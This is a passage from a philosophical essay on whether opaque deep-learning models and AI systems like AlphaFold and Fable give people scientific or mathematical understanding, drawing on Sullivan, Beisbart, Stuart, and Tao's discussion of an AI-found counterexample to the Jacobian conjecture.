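Saliency maps don't fill this gap. Each map concerns only one picture, and a slightly different picture might have a very different map. In 2018 researchers tested several methods of making these maps. They scrambled either the network's parameters or the labels in its training data, which should have changed the maps. Some widely used methods failed these tests, so a sensible-looking map is not always evidence that a network uses sensible features.

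Sullivan could answer that a network relying on the wrong features is a case of link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart's strongest point is their reply that link uncertainty and understanding of the model can't be neatly separated. When doctors discover that a network treats asthma as a sign of low risk, they learn something about how the network works, and from this they learn that it is a poor guide to treatment.

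Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), tries to reconcile the optimists with the sceptics. He imagines a scientist who knows how to train a network and interpret its outputs, but knows little about what it does in between. One of his examples is a set of 32 networks that forecast the weather in 2021. They did only slightly worse than a leading conventional model, although their developers used almost no scientific knowledge about the weather. If such a network correctly predicts a thunderstorm, does the scientist understand why the storm occurred?

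He looks for conditions on which several theories of understanding could agree. The scientist needs an explanation that is correct in its main respects, has to accept it with good reason, and must be able to use it to draw further conclusions. He reconstructs the network's prediction as an argument:

1. Yesterday, the temperature, air pressure and so on had the values *x*.
2. The weather changes in the way described by the function *f* that the network computes.
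3. Therefore, today they will have the values *f(x)*.

The premises may be true, but the second one doesn't mention a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism. Perhaps someone could break *f* down into statements that do, in which case the network would contain an explanation. The scientist doesn't know whether this is possible, and so has no explanation to accept or use.

Nobody can follow all the calculations of a conventional weather simulation either, but its programmers built it on the physical equations that govern the motion of fluids, so they know that its forecasts rest on laws of nature. Beisbart therefore thinks the problem with a deep network is that scientists lack an informative description of what it does with facts about the weather, not that they can't check every step.

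Low link uncertainty won't necessarily provide such a description. Scientists might have excellent evidence that a network tracks correlations in the weather and still not know whether it contains anything that would explain a storm. Beisbart adds that if a network did contain a possible explanation, finding out whether it was the actual one might count as reducing link uncertainty. Sullivan's idea is therefore most useful for testing an explanation people already have in mind.

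Researchers have occasionally extracted an explanation from a network. In 2023 Lemos and colleagues trained a network on observations of the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed it to represent forces between pairs of bodies and assumed Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out", though he considers it a significant achievement.

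People can also learn about causes by running a model with and without a suspected cause. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger did this with a climate model based on another kind of machine learning. The model reproduced the observed rise in global temperature only when they included the effect of human greenhouse-gas emissions. If the model is accurate, this is evidence that emissions are at least part of the cause.

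Beisbart accepts that scientists can learn a great deal by this method without looking inside the model, provided that changing the input does not go along with a change in some other cause that the model leaves out. The pneumonia network would violate this condition if its inputs didn't include treatment. Changing a patient's record from "no asthma" to "asthma" would lower the predicted risk, and anyone who applied the method would conclude that asthma saves lives. Even when the method works, it identifies one cause without explaining how that cause produces its effect.

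He concludes that deep networks can improve people's understanding of a subject by revealing connections within it, and can provide information from which people build explanations. But someone who only receives a correct prediction typically doesn't understand why it came true. This seems the best way to settle the dispute, because it allows for everything Sullivan shows people can learn from opaque models and also explains why so many scientists feel that a good forecast hasn't improved their understanding.

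### Skill in using a model

People can gain pragmatic understanding from a model, as well as an understanding of why something happens. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025), Stuart argues that someone has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if they have the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully to achieve their goals, and deserve credit for having gained those skills. Good eyesight is an ability, but it takes no effort to acquire and doesn't amount to understanding. Spotting a tumour in an X-ray is a skill, because people have to learn and practise it, and have some control over how they use it.

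Stuart denies that present AI systems have pragmatic understanding, because he doesn't think they can be responsible for what they do. He thinks most philosophers of AI share this view about responsibility, but acknowledges that it is controversial. None of Tamir and Shech's indicators concerns responsibility, so a network could score perfectly on all of them and still lack pragmatic understanding.

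But he thinks AI can increase this kind of understanding in people. One of his examples is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. He says that any laboratory that uses it has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding, since AlphaFold contributes abilities and the scientists contribute skill and responsibility. Elsewhere he describes AI as a tool, and says that people who learn to use a tool come to understand primarily the tool, and only indirectly whatever they use it on.

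His description of AI as a tool is safer to rely on. Researchers might become expert at choosing which proteins to submit to AlphaFold, recognising doubtful predictions and using good ones to design experiments. They would have learned something valuable, but they might have little idea why a chain of amino acids folds into one shape and not another.

Thinking of AI as a tool also avoids a dispute about whether these models represent anything, since a tool can be useful without doing so, as a hammer is without representing a nail. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares machine-learning models to highly idealised toy models, which can teach scientists something without resembling their targets. Stuart notes that other philosophers doubt whether such models represent anything and would judge them by how well they serve a purpose.

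Stuart argues that people often need skills to understand an explanation, since they have to be able to use the concepts in it. Practice with a model could therefore help someone grasp an explanation, but it would not supply the explanation.

### Digesting a counterexample

In mathematics, people can sometimes establish beyond doubt that an AI system's answer is correct, which makes it easier to see what else understanding requires. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture for three or more variables. The conjecture is about functions that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example,

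F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

turns (1, 2) into (5, 2). Another function of the same type undoes this by turning (u, v) into (u − v², v).

The conjecture gives a test for when this is possible. A function's Jacobian determinant, which mathematicians calculate from its rates of change, measures how much the function stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. For F it is

1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1

wherever the region is. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then some function of the same type undoes the original one. To disprove this, it is enough to find a function that has a constant, non-zero determinant but turns two different lists into the same list. Nothing can undo such a function, because there is no way to tell which of the two lists it started from.

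Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, discussed the result that month in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. He noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify, and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Mathematicians can check it by calculating the determinant and then applying the function to the two lists, without knowing how Fable works. This fits Sullivan's claim that opacity needn't prevent understanding, because mathematicians can study the counterexample itself. A weather network would give them only a forecast, and any explanation would still be hidden in the parameters.

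But checking the counterexample establishes only that the conjecture is false. It doesn't explain why the determinant stays constant when it could have varied from point to point. So low uncertainty about the answer is not enough for understanding. Sullivan doesn't claim otherwise, since she thinks a model must also help answer an explanatory question. She leaves open what should connect a model to its target in mathematics, where the link may not be empirical.

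Someone could correctly calculate the determinant of the much simpler function F and learn nothing more. Someone who understands the calculation will notice that F leaves *y* unchanged and adds to *x* only a term that depends on *y*. They can then see that (x + y³, y) must also have a determinant of 1, as must any function that instead adds some other power of *y* to *x*. They can also see that this reasoning fails for (x + y², y + x²), whose determinant is 1 − 4xy. A person who only checked F would have to start again with each new function, and so lacks the ability that Hills requires for understanding.

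To understand the real counterexample, mathematicians similarly have to work out which of its features are essential and which they could change. They also have to connect it with what they already know and ask, for example, whether anything like it could work with only two variables. Tao's remark about brute force gives them some reason to expect to find a pattern. AI can help with this too, but people would also have to work to understand any further explanation it gave.

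In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

When people solved mathematical problems themselves, a solution was strong evidence that someone understood more than before. A mathematician who settled a famous conjecture had usually developed new ideas along the way and could teach them to others. A solution from an AI system may contain equally good ideas, but people can confirm that it is correct without learning any of them, so it is much weaker evidence that anyone's understanding has improved.

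A correct answer is still worth having before anyone understands it. Mathematicians no longer need to spend years trying to prove the Jacobian conjecture for three variables, and can study a particular function instead. But studying that function doesn't raise the score on a benchmark that counts only solved problems, so a company that wants a higher score has more reason to move on to the next conjecture.
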